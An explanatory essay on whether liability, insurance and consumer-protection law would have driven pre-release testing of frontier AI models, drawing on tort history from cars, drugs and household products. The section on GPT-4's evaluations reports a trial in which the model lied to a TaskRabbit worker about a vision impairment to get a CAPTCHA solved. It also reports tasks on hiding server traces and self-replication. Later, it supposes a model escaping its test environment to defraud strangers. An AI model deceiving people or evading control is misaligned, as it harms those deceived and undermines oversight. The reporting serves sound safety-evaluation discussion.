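# Would liability, insurance and consumer-protection law have forced AI developers to test frontier models before release?

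## What counts as pre-release testing, and what had developers done before the law pressed them?

Pre-release testing of an AI model is the planned examination of its behavior or abilities before the developer offers it to the public. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the leading developers now test most of theirs this way. They began before any court, insurer or consumer agency required it, largely for reasons that came out of AI safety research.

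When a company has just finished training a model and its competitors are close behind, every month of waiting costs it sales, and a test may reveal a problem that takes another month to fix. The company might still test before release because its own staff insist on it or because an AI statute requires it. Without either, the pressure would have to come from injured people who sue, insurers who pay the damages, and public authorities that police how companies treat consumers, all under general law not written with AI in mind.

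### Two kinds of test

Much depends on the kind of test. Consumer-harm testing checks whether a model injures its ordinary users, for example by encouraging self-harm or giving dangerous medical advice. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model could cause or help cause large-scale harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human direction. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through both. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes them in its system card, a safety report on the model.

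To test for harm to consumers, OpenAI's staff built a set of prompts meant to draw out advice on self-harm and measured how often the model gave it. Software classifiers and human reviewers judged the answers. The procedure was automated enough for staff to repeat it on successive versions during training and compare the scores. When deliberately probed, an early version could advise on or encourage self-harm, and OpenAI trained the release version to refuse more such requests.

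The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, ran the dangerous capability evaluation. It tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether such a program, given a rented cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and hiring people through the errand service TaskRabbit. In one trial, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved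 the CAPTCHA. ARC nonetheless found the versions it tried ineffective at autonomous replication overall.

For a lawyer, the important difference between the two tests is who gets hurt. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice is a customer, who leaves behind a record of the conversation and perhaps a family able to sue. Autonomous replication had hurt nobody by 2023, and its victims, if it ever had any, might never have used the model. Economists of accident law make a similar distinction between product accidents, which injure a firm's customers, and non-product accidents, which injure strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces already push companies to prevent product accidents, since customers can go elsewhere, but push them much less to prevent catastrophes that harm strangers. Phishing is harder to classify. A model that drafts convincing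 phishing emails harms people other than its user, but one at a time, and whether that counts as large-scale harm depends on how many emails are sent.

### Lawsuits, insurers and consumer authorities

Private lawsuits rest mainly on tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. An obvious example is skipping a cheap test that would have revealed the danger. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injury it causes even if the seller was careful, so the argument is about the product rather than the company's conduct. The plaintiff may allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's plan, present in every unit, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiff may also allege failure to warn,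 meaning that the seller did not tell users of a risk it knew or should have known. None of these rules requires testing. They influence companies through the prospect of damages, which works badly on a company that is judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Some writers still think this prospect matters a good deal to developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who submit to government-authorized private overseers should receive protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model, an offer that would attract only companies that expect such suits.

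Companies pass some of this risk on to insurers. Under liability insurance, an insurer pays what the insured owes to people it has harmed. Because its own money is at stake, the insurer may charge riskier clients more, monitor them, or refuse to cover a company that will not follow a given safety practice, such as testing. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, speaks of a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. He sees real potential for this effect in frontier AI but does not expect the market to realize it unaided, and he recommends a narrow legal mandate to insure against catastrophic losses. Insurers can also protect themselves with an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss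 from the policy. This is much easier than inspecting a client's models, and it leaves the insurer little reason to care whether the client tests for that loss.

In the United States, the main consumer-protection authorities are the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general. They enforce federal and state statutes on unfair or deceptive practices, which cover misleading claims and conduct that causes unjustified harm to consumers. Unlike a private plaintiff, they can demand documents before anyone has proved an injury, and can settle a case on terms that govern the company's future conduct. It is much easier for them to bring a case against a developer that advertises a chatbot as safe for children without having checked than against one that says nothing about biological weapons and whose users come to no harm.

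### What developers did, and when

Any claim about what the law would have made developers do has to be compared with what they did without it, which can be dated fairly precisely.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. By release it had engaged more than 50, from fields that included biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the security experts found that the model could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks to exploit them. Specialists who asked about weapons often got answers too vague or inaccurate to use. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch, partly, it said, because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards.

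This first round of testing was limited. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and a model that fails a task may succeed after such training. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. According to the system card, a reliable judgment of the released model would require experiments with both the final version and fine-tuning. Testing driven by law would therefore not have needed to be very good to match the voluntary testing of early 2023.

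The GPT-4 tests were also a one-time exercise, with no published rule about what a bad result would mean. Anthropic published such a rule six months later in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 19. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and required stricter precautions at each higher level. A model would reach the third level if, with further work costing less than 1% of its training budget, it could either substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of autonomous replication, defined as a 50% overall success rate on a listed set of tasks. Anthropic promised to test periodically for warning signs, to pause training if a model's abilities were about to outstrip its precautions, and to release no third-level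 model until thorough adversarial testing had found no risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI also promised to test versions trained specifically for the misuse in question, which addressed one of the gaps in ARC's work on GPT-4.

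Both companies' promises concerned catastrophic harm. Anthropic defined this as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model, and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other work. OpenAI's definition was similar. A chatbot whose responses led one teenager to self-harm would have crossed neither company's threshold, whatever its scores on the internal self-harm tests.

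The British and American governments announced their testing bodies just before and during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on November 1 and 2, 2023, though they are sometimes said to have founded them afterward. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a parliamentary committee that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on October 26. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute grew out of a four-month-old government taskforce, opened on the summit's last day, and was to test new frontier models before and after release. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the American announcement to November 1.

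The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Sunak as saying at the close of the summit that until then developers had been "the only people testing the safety of new AI models". Sunak's remark omits ARC, which had tested GPT-4, but only because OpenAI let it. The new institutes also depended on developers' permission. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* notes that the British institute is not a regulator. The American institute obtained access to major new OpenAI and Anthropic models, before and after release, through agreements that the companies signed in August 2024. The first American wrongful-death suit over a chatbot came two months later.

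As of late 2026, no federal statute requires an American developer to test a model before release. The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 encourages early government access to models but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 are also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The European Union regulates such models directly through its AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the act's requirements alongside the company's own Preparedness Framework.

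### Likelihood, delay and coverage

The counterfactual here is what would have happened without voluntary testing inspired by AI safety concerns. Removing that testing means removing the government institutes as well as the company documents. The British institute's brief included the risk of humanity losing control of AI, so it also owed much to those concerns. Anthropic drew on "emerging government policy proposals" as well as advice from ARC's evaluation team. If the government institutes stayed in the counterfactual, they might bring about the testing by themselves, and we would learn nothing about the effect of courts or insurers.

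Three things remain to be estimated. The first is the likelihood that lawsuits, insurers and consumer authorities would ever have produced systematic testing, meaning planned tests before each major release at most of the leading developers. The second is the delay, or how much later that testing would have begun than it did. The third is coverage, or what the tests would have looked for.

Likelihood and delay may be very different for consumer-harm testing and dangerous capability evaluations, so each needs its own estimates. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that law-driven testing of a given kind has begun by date *t*, with a separate curve for each kind. The height at which a curve levels off is the likelihood of that kind of testing, and the curve's distance to the right of the real starting date is the delay. Comparing the two curves gives the coverage. The real starting date is March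 2023 if the GPT-4 tests count, or September 2023 if only a standing commitment does. Those six months will hardly matter if the delay runs to years.

The best guide to likelihood is how often the same pressures led other industries to test their products, and whether those industries resembled AI in relevant ways, such as how easily an injured person could trace the injury to the product. Delay can be estimated from the time between the first injuries and routine testing in those industries, and from how fast the AI cases have moved. There is more direct evidence on coverage, namely what plaintiffs have alleged, what insurers have asked about or excluded, and what harms the authorities have had the power to pursue.

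The AI evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from older industries, because developers were already testing voluntarily when the first chatbot death suits arrived. A plaintiff in 2025 could cite a system card published by the defendant's competitor as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. Without voluntary testing, that card would not have existed and the negligence claim would have been harder to make, so recent lawsuits may make the law look stronger than it would have been on its own. But voluntary testing may also have prevented injuries that would have led people to sue sooner, and to that extent the lawsuits make the law look slower than it would have been.

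## How could the fear of being sued make a company test its product first?

If a company expects tort law to make it pay for the injuries its product causes, a test that prevents those injuries may save more money than it costs. Economists call this effect deterrence. The company's incentive to test depends on its expected liability, which is the probability that it will have to pay multiplied by the amount.

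Under ideal conditions, the threat of liability makes a company take exactly the right amount of care. Trout lists the conditions: companies are rational, uninsured and fully informed, markets work properly, and courts enforce liability fully. Economists can then prove that a company will keep adding precautions until the next dollar spent on them prevents only a dollar of harm. Under strict liability, it does this because it must pay for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence, less care would make it liable and more would gain it nothing.

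### The Hand formula

In a negligence case, a court must decide how much care was enough. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute about a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat if anyone had noticed the leak, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. Judge Learned Hand (1947) ruled that the company responsible for the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours and must bear part of the loss.

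Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (*L*). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which *B* < *PL*. All three quantities depend on the circumstances. For example, a storm or a crowded harbor raises *P*, and *B* includes the hardship to an attendant who lives aboard and "must go ashore at times".

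As an illustration of the formula, suppose a test costs $5 million to run and another $50 million by delaying the product's release. It has a 50% chance of catching a defect that would cause $200 million of harm and that the company could fix for free. *B* is then $55 million and *PL* is $100 million, so a company that skips the test is negligent. For $55 million, the test prevents an expected $100 million of harm to society. If courts make the company pay for all the harm, the test also saves the company an expected $100 million, so it tests. If they make it pay for only a tenth, the test saves it $10 million, so it does not test.

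This company breaks even on the test if it expects to pay for 55% of the harm, and that threshold comes mostly from the delay. Without the delay, the test would cost only $5 million, and the company would run it even if it expected to pay for a tenth of the harm. Weak liability may therefore be enough to get a developer to run quick automated tests, like OpenAI's self-harm prompts for GPT-4, but not to hold back a finished model for six months. Delay also tends to cost the company more than it costs society, because when customers buy from a competitor instead, the company loses the sale but the customers still get a product.

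A company might pay for so little of the harm it does for several reasons. Some victims learn too late what injured them, or cannot prove whose product was responsible. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, handled asbestos from 1936 to 1969 before doctors diagnosed his lung disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp*, Judge Wisdom (1973) explained that asbestosis usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear, and that in practice nobody can determine which exposure caused it. Borel died before the trial, which his side won. Ball notes that the vast majority of American tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and that many states cap some kinds of damages. When losses are catastrophic, the company may also be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what it owes. But courts have awarded strikingly different sums for similar injuries, so a company may also fear a verdict larger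 than the harm it did.

### Is there a duty to test?

Many American courts have refused to recognize a duty to test separate from the duties to design a product safely and to warn of its dangers. Bexis (2010), on a blog written from the point of view of drug and device makers' defense lawyers, collected more than 50 such rulings. In the most widely cited, a 1989 case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that companies test to discover dangers, and should then change the product or warn people. If a product is already safe and carries adequate warnings, failing to test it has injured nobody. In the illustrative example, too, the test is worth $100 million only because the company fixes what it finds.

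Bexis deliberately included only rejections, so the list does not show how courts divide. A Pennsylvania court quoted in the same post declined to follow a 1973 federal decision, *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug*, which held that a jury had enough evidence to find that a drug maker had tested inadequately. But the rejections are numerous, the argument behind them is good, and some courts have overturned verdicts because of it. In 2000, Iowa's supreme court ordered a new trial over a smoke detector because the trial judge had let the jury consider negligent testing as a separate claim.

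Poor testing still matters as evidence. In a 1998 case against General Motors, a New Jersey court said that it could help explain why a design was defective. But it is hard for plaintiffs to show that a better test would have revealed something. In 1985, a California court would not presume that the studies a plaintiff wanted from a contraceptive maker would have established that the product caused the harm. If nobody has done the study, the plaintiff may have no way to prove what it would have found. This could be less of a problem with AI, because an expert who gets access to a model may be able to run the missing test within weeks, whereas a long clinical trial can't feasibly be repeated for a lawsuit.

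A skipped test gives nobody a legal claim unless someone is injured. A developer that skips a biological weapons evaluation owes no damages if its model never helps anyone make such a weapon.

### What a company should have known

Hand's formula requires an estimate of *P*, and a company that has not tested its product may have only a poor one. Courts deal with this by considering what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The rule is unusually clear in Massachusetts, where the model jury instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), require a seller to warn of a risk that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing beforehand would have revealed, even if the seller did not know of it.

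The rule dates from a 1998 case about breast implants. Until then, Massachusetts warranty law presumed that sellers knew every risk of their products, including risks nobody could have discovered. The state's highest court dropped this presumption because no company could meet that standard. It now holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. The change helped manufacturers, but it also made pre-release testing part of the legal standard. A company that claims a risk was undiscoverable has to be ready to argue about which tests would have been reasonable.

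In design cases, Massachusetts jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product's performance. These factors closely resemble Hand's. The plaintiff must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For an AI developer, that design might be further training, a filter on the model's answers or a restriction on who can use it. A test could help the plaintiff show both that the original model was dangerous and that the altered one was safer.

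How much testing is reasonable depends partly on what others have already found. ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a law reporter's summary of the asbestos case, faults the manufacturers both for not testing their products and for not using research that had been public for more than 30 years. According to Wisdom, experts universally accepted the hazard of asbestosis by the mid-1930s. He also describes a 1945 study in which researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short for the disease to show in most people. A manufacturer could have run the same study in good faith and learned little about the hazard.

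### How a few companies' tests can raise the standard for all

A company accused of negligence will often reply that its competitors did the same. Hand (1932) had rejected this as a complete defense in *The T. J. Hooper*, 15 years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges north from Virginia each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a radio receiver that would have let its crew hear the storm warnings and take shelter, and the court held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that an industry's habits are evidence of what is reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts make the final decision.

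Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite the case as one in which reasonable practice overrode common practice. Hand's finding was narrower, since only some tugs had radios and there was no settled custom to override. He reasoned that when some owners had thought radios necessary, a court could at least say that those owners were right and the others too slack. By the same reasoning, AI testing does not have to be universal before it counts against developers who skip it. A single competitor's system card may be enough to show that a test was possible and affordable.

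*Avoiding product liability claims*, a legal article on how much testing is enough, warns manufacturers that plaintiffs will point to omitted tests that the industry typically performs, or merely could perform. Similarly, the Massachusetts jury instructions let jurors consider whether a safety feature is common in the industry, but compliance with an industry standard is not decisive, because the standard may have been too lax or too strict.

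Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. "Legal force" is a strong term for this, since a jury may treat such a framework as evidence of reasonable care but may also decide that it was inadequate or went too far.

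Some company still has to be the first to take a precaution. Tug owners had their own reason to buy radios, since a storm could sink their tugs as well as other people's barges. Without the testing that AI safety concerns inspired, a plaintiff would have had to persuade a court that the entire AI industry had lagged, using only the Hand formula and expert testimony. Courts can accept that argument, but it is much harder for a judge or jury to assess than a comparison between tugs that had radios and tugs that did not.

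### Why a company might prefer not to know

A test can also make a company's legal position worse. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a jury may see a test report that describes a danger. If the company released the product anyway, the plaintiff can argue that it knowingly exposed people to the danger. That may justify punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant.

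Suppose the company in the earlier example cannot fix the defect and will release the product regardless. If the defect is there, the company still expects to pay a tenth of the harm, or $20 million. Suppose also that having a test report showing the defect in its files would add $60 million in punitive damages. The test has a 50% chance of producing that report, so it adds $30 million to the company's expected liability without preventing any harm. The company would refuse the test even if it were free and instant.

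A company therefore has the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of problems it cannot easily fix. A developer that finds its model giving advice on self-harm can train it to refuse, but a dangerous ability that comes from the model's general skill at chemistry or programming may be much harder to remove without spoiling the product. This disincentive to test is mainly American, since punitive damages and broad demands for documents are much less common in continental Europe.

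Companies sometimes avoid finding things out. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. This happened under a regulator, so it is poor evidence about lawsuits. But it suggests that an organization with a great deal to lose from an accident may still not look for what could cause one.

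But a company that did not test still owes compensation for harm from dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, so in the modified example it avoids only punitive damages. Refusing to test can also look bad at trial. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machine maker Ingersoll-Rand. Some of its competitors already used various safety features, but one of its managers testified that the company had tested no additional ones and called such testing a "complete waste of time". The court concluded that the company had not done enough to reduce the risks of a foreseeable misuse.

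Courts can also penalize willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a danger one already suspects. A company that suspects a defect and cancels the test for it may then fare no better in court than one that ran the test. But the plaintiff has to prove the suspicion, which is easier if the company planned a test and called it off, because it probably left emails about it. The threat of punishment is therefore weaker for a company that never considered testing and has no such records.

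A company can also have its lawyers commission a test and may be able to keep their report from the plaintiff, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, however, and it may fail if the company would have run the test for business reasons anyway. A company that wants to use its testing to show a jury that it was careful will generally have to disclose the results. A test that nobody outside the company hears about also cannot raise the standard for its competitors the way the radios did.

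Good records may protect a company more often than they hurt it. Kierans and colleagues report that Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, attorneys and insurers about nuclear security and found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages its risks can significantly reduce its liability. This is encouraging for a developer that tests, finds a problem and fixes it, but less helpful to one that expects to find a problem it cannot fix.

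### Tort law as America's default for frontier AI

These rules apply to AI developers even though nobody wrote them for AI. In April 2025, Ball called tort liability "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development". He considers it almost certain that developers are already liable for at least some harms, with courts left to settle the details case by case unless legislatures do so first. The most prominent AI bills proposed in the US by then also relied on negligence for enforcement. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The fact that tort law applies when no more specific rules exist does not show how strongly it affects what developers do.

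Ball himself thinks tort law does some of this job badly. So few cases reach trial that courts produce little precedent, and a developer may wait years to learn which tests would satisfy a jury. His main objection is to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model to harm someone else. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will become a similarly basic technology. Negligence also depends on what harm was reasonably foreseeable, which he considers a perilous question to ask about something with as many uses as intelligence.

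The telephone comparison is not entirely convincing, because developers train their models to answer some requests and refuse others, whereas a phone company does not shape what callers say. Makers of ordinary products do not get such a broad exemption either. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a seller is responsible for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ball's worry about foreseeability is more convincing, and testing strengthens it. A developer can hardly claim that phishing was unforeseeable if it has measured how well its model writes phishing emails, but it could try to if it had never checked.

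Ball's objection does not cover harm that a model causes without a customer misusing it. He writes that if a model escaped from its test environment during an evaluation of its autonomy and began defrauding strangers online, OpenAI could and likely should face tort liability.

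## How long did liability take to produce safety testing of cars, drugs and household products?

Injured people could sue the makers of cars, drugs and household goods long before any of these industries routinely tested its products for safety. Each industry began routine testing when Congress passed a statute, usually soon after a scandal. Liability had some influence, but economists and lawyers still argue about how much.

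### Cars

Early car makers were rarely liable to injured drivers. Under a rule called privity, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers, and car makers sold to dealers. New York's highest court abandoned this rule for cars in a case brought by Donald MacPherson, who was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it.

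In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo ruled on products that are reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made. A manufacturer that knows people other than the buyer will use such a product without testing it again must take care to protect those people. Buick therefore could not sell the finished car "without subjecting the component parts to ordinary and simple tests". The dissenting judge thought this went too far. The wheel supplier had a good reputation, and none of the 80,000 wheels it had sold Buick had been found to contain bad wood before this accident.

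New York judges expected car makers to do some testing as early as 1916, but the rule spread slowly. According to Van Detta's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), New York's intermediate appeals courts hindered the development of product-injury law about as often as they helped it. Indiana courts dropped the privity requirement from negligence cases only in the early 1960s. The rule also covered only faulty parts that might cause an accident. Courts took another half century after 1916 to decide whether a car had to protect its occupants in accidents with other causes.

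General Motors started crash-testing cars against a barrier at its proving ground in 1934, more than 30 years before appeals courts began to recognize that car makers had a duty to make cars safer in a crash.

The leading case against such a duty concerned Roy Evans, who died when another car hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon. The Chevrolet's X-shaped frame had no steel rails along the sides, and his widow claimed, among other things, that General Motors had been negligent in failing to test the design. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Knoch (1966) rejected her claim without a trial. In his view, the company had to test the frame only for the car's intended purpose, which did not include collisions, even foreseeable ones. He wrote that General Motors could also foresee people driving into water, yet nobody suggested that it had to fit cars with pontoons. He thought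 any requirement that cars be safe in a crash should come from legislatures.

Mrs. Evans's evidence was much like the evidence about radios in *The T. J. Hooper*. A competitor advertised its side rails as protection, as General Motors had in a 1959 advertisement for its Oldsmobile. The court refused to infer a duty from the fact that some cars had the rails. A competitor's better practice may therefore be of little help to a plaintiff until judges accept that the company must guard against that kind of harm.

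Congress did pass a law later that year, amid public alarm about traffic deaths, which the dissenting judge in the Evans case put at more than 45,000 a year. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to set safety standards and manufacturers to certify that their cars met them. Manufacturers practically had to crash some cars to certify that they met one of the first standards, which took effect in January 1968 and limited how far the steering column could move back toward the driver when a car hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour.

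The prospect of the law had already changed what companies sold. Dual brakes, anchor points for shoulder belts and collapsible steering columns became standard on most 1967 models, but only after the congressional hearings, when legislation had become inevitable. More than 30 years of private crash tests had not brought these features into most cars.

A federal appeals court considered injuries from steering columns at about the same time. In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, and the steering mechanism was driven back into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Gibson (1968) cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. He held that because collisions are inevitable, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.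 The ruling only gave Larsen the right to a trial, and it came four years after his injury, when the federal standard on steering columns was already in force.

Other courts took even longer. According to Go Syfert's *Evans v. Gen. Motors Corp* (1966), an entry in a database of legal citations, the court that ruled against Mrs. Evans overruled its decision in 1977, and Mississippi's supreme court abandoned a similar rule only in 1985.

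Public crash ratings also began with a statute, a 1972 law on information for car buyers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the federal standards, began crashing new models at 35 miles an hour under that law in 1979 and publishing the results. Low ratings threaten a company's sales rather than adding to its legal costs. Insurers later ran and published their own crash tests.

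### Drugs

Before 1938, American drug law mostly regulated what companies claimed about their ingredients. A company could legally sell a drug without checking whether it was poisonous, as the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee did in 1937.

Doctors were already safely using sulfanilamide tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections when a salesman reported in June 1937 that customers in the South wanted a liquid version (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Harold Watkins, the chief chemist at the drug company Massengill, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then the company sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children killed,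 although inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. A few simple animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because it was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the manufacturer, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the official record of one prosecution, shows a guilty plea and a fine of $9,300. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the company's fine at $26,000, which was the most the law allowed and about $250 for each death.

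A company that skips such a cheap test of such a deadly product is plainly negligent under Hand's formula. In 1852, New York's highest court had let a customer recover damages from a company that put a false label on a poison, even though the customer had bought it from a druggist. Cardozo built his ruling against Buick on that case. Drug makers had therefore faced the threat of damages for 85 years, at least in New York, when Massengill shipped its elixir. The company's owner still denied any responsibility and said he could not have foreseen the results.

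Liability may have made other companies in the industry more careful, but one careless company still killed more than 100 people.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a history on the FDA's website. Public outcry over the elixir got the bill passed with stronger rules on drugs, and President Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938, about nine months after the first shipments. Companies now had to run safety tests and submit the results to the FDA before they could sell a new drug, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*. The whole process took longer than nine months, since most of the drafting and bargaining was over before anyone died.

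Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never won approval in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. Ballentine credits the 1938 act with preventing an even greater tragedy than the elixir, but the scandal abroad still revived another stalled bill, which became the Drug Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to show through controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas previously they could begin selling if the agency did not object in time.

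### Household products

The most important court ruling on household products was *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which California's supreme court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective home power tool. William Greenman was using the tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck his forehead. Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the opinion, had argued for strict liability since a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, partly because he expected it to reduce hazards. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) names *Greenman* and a 1965 statement of the law by the American Law Institute as the canonical sources of modern strict product liability.

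Neither the ruling nor the 1965 statement required a test. Testing requirements came with the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which Congress passed after a national commission estimated that household products were involved in 30,000 deaths and 20 million injuries a year. The act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can set standards, seek fines and order recalls. A manufacturer had to certify, based on its own tests, that its product met any federal standard that applied, but many products had no standard. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) quotes a 1985 study by Kip Viscusi, who saw no marked improvement in accident trends after the commission opened. Electrical goods were better covered because a laboratory supported by fire insurers had tested them since the 1890s.

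Mandatory outside testing came much later, and only for children's products. In 1914, doctors in Baltimore described a boy who died of lead poisoning after chewing the paint off his crib. The federal government banned lead paint on toys in 1978, but in 2007 companies had to recall millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring manufacturers to have independent laboratories test children's products before sale.

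By then, strict liability was 45 years old. It may have done less about lead than about power tools because a family can rarely trace lead poisoning to a particular toy, while Greenman knew at once which machine had injured him. The damage from lead builds up slowly, has several possible sources and may be a loss of ability too small for anyone to notice.

### Did liability make products safer?

Fear of lawsuits might soon have led companies to run the tests credited to statutes, even without the statutes. Researchers have looked for the influence of liability mainly by asking companies about it and comparing accident rates.

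George Eads and Peter Reuter took the first approach in *Designing Safer Products*, a 1983 study for the research organization RAND. They interviewed product safety officials at major manufacturers and reviewed the legal and scholarly literature. They found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did, as Goldberg and Zipursky report, but that it often gave designers no clear guidance. A company may learn from a verdict that its product was too dangerous without learning which design or test would have satisfied the jury. Safety officials may also overrate a threat that justifies their own jobs, so these interviews are better evidence that companies worried about liability than that they tested because of it.

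Polinsky and Shavell exclude such interviews because interviews do not measure accidents. They argue that liability for the most popular products adds little safety, probably too little to justify its legal costs, because buyers avoid products with a dangerous reputation and regulators watch popular products closely. Their argument does not cover strangers injured by a product.

Product lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. If liability makes products safer, accidents should have fallen faster in those years. George Priest found no such change in national accident rates, although his figures included many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products. Small-aircraft manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but Robert Martin found that the fatal accident rate fell less steeply after 1970 than before. Lawsuits over the childhood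 vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed the same.

Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, as Goldberg and Zipursky point out. An aircraft has to stay in the air to be of any use, so its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even without lawsuits. Vaccine makers have few alternative designs. Cars are a better comparison for most consumer goods, and the main study of cars is John Graham's, in *The Liability Maze* (1991).

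Graham used two methods. He first ran a regression, a statistical analysis that tries to separate the effects of several causes, on American traffic deaths from 1950 to 1988. He measured liability by the number of reported cases each year in which someone claimed that a car had protected its occupants badly in a crash. More liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Graham found that federal safety regulation was one of the main reasons deaths fell.

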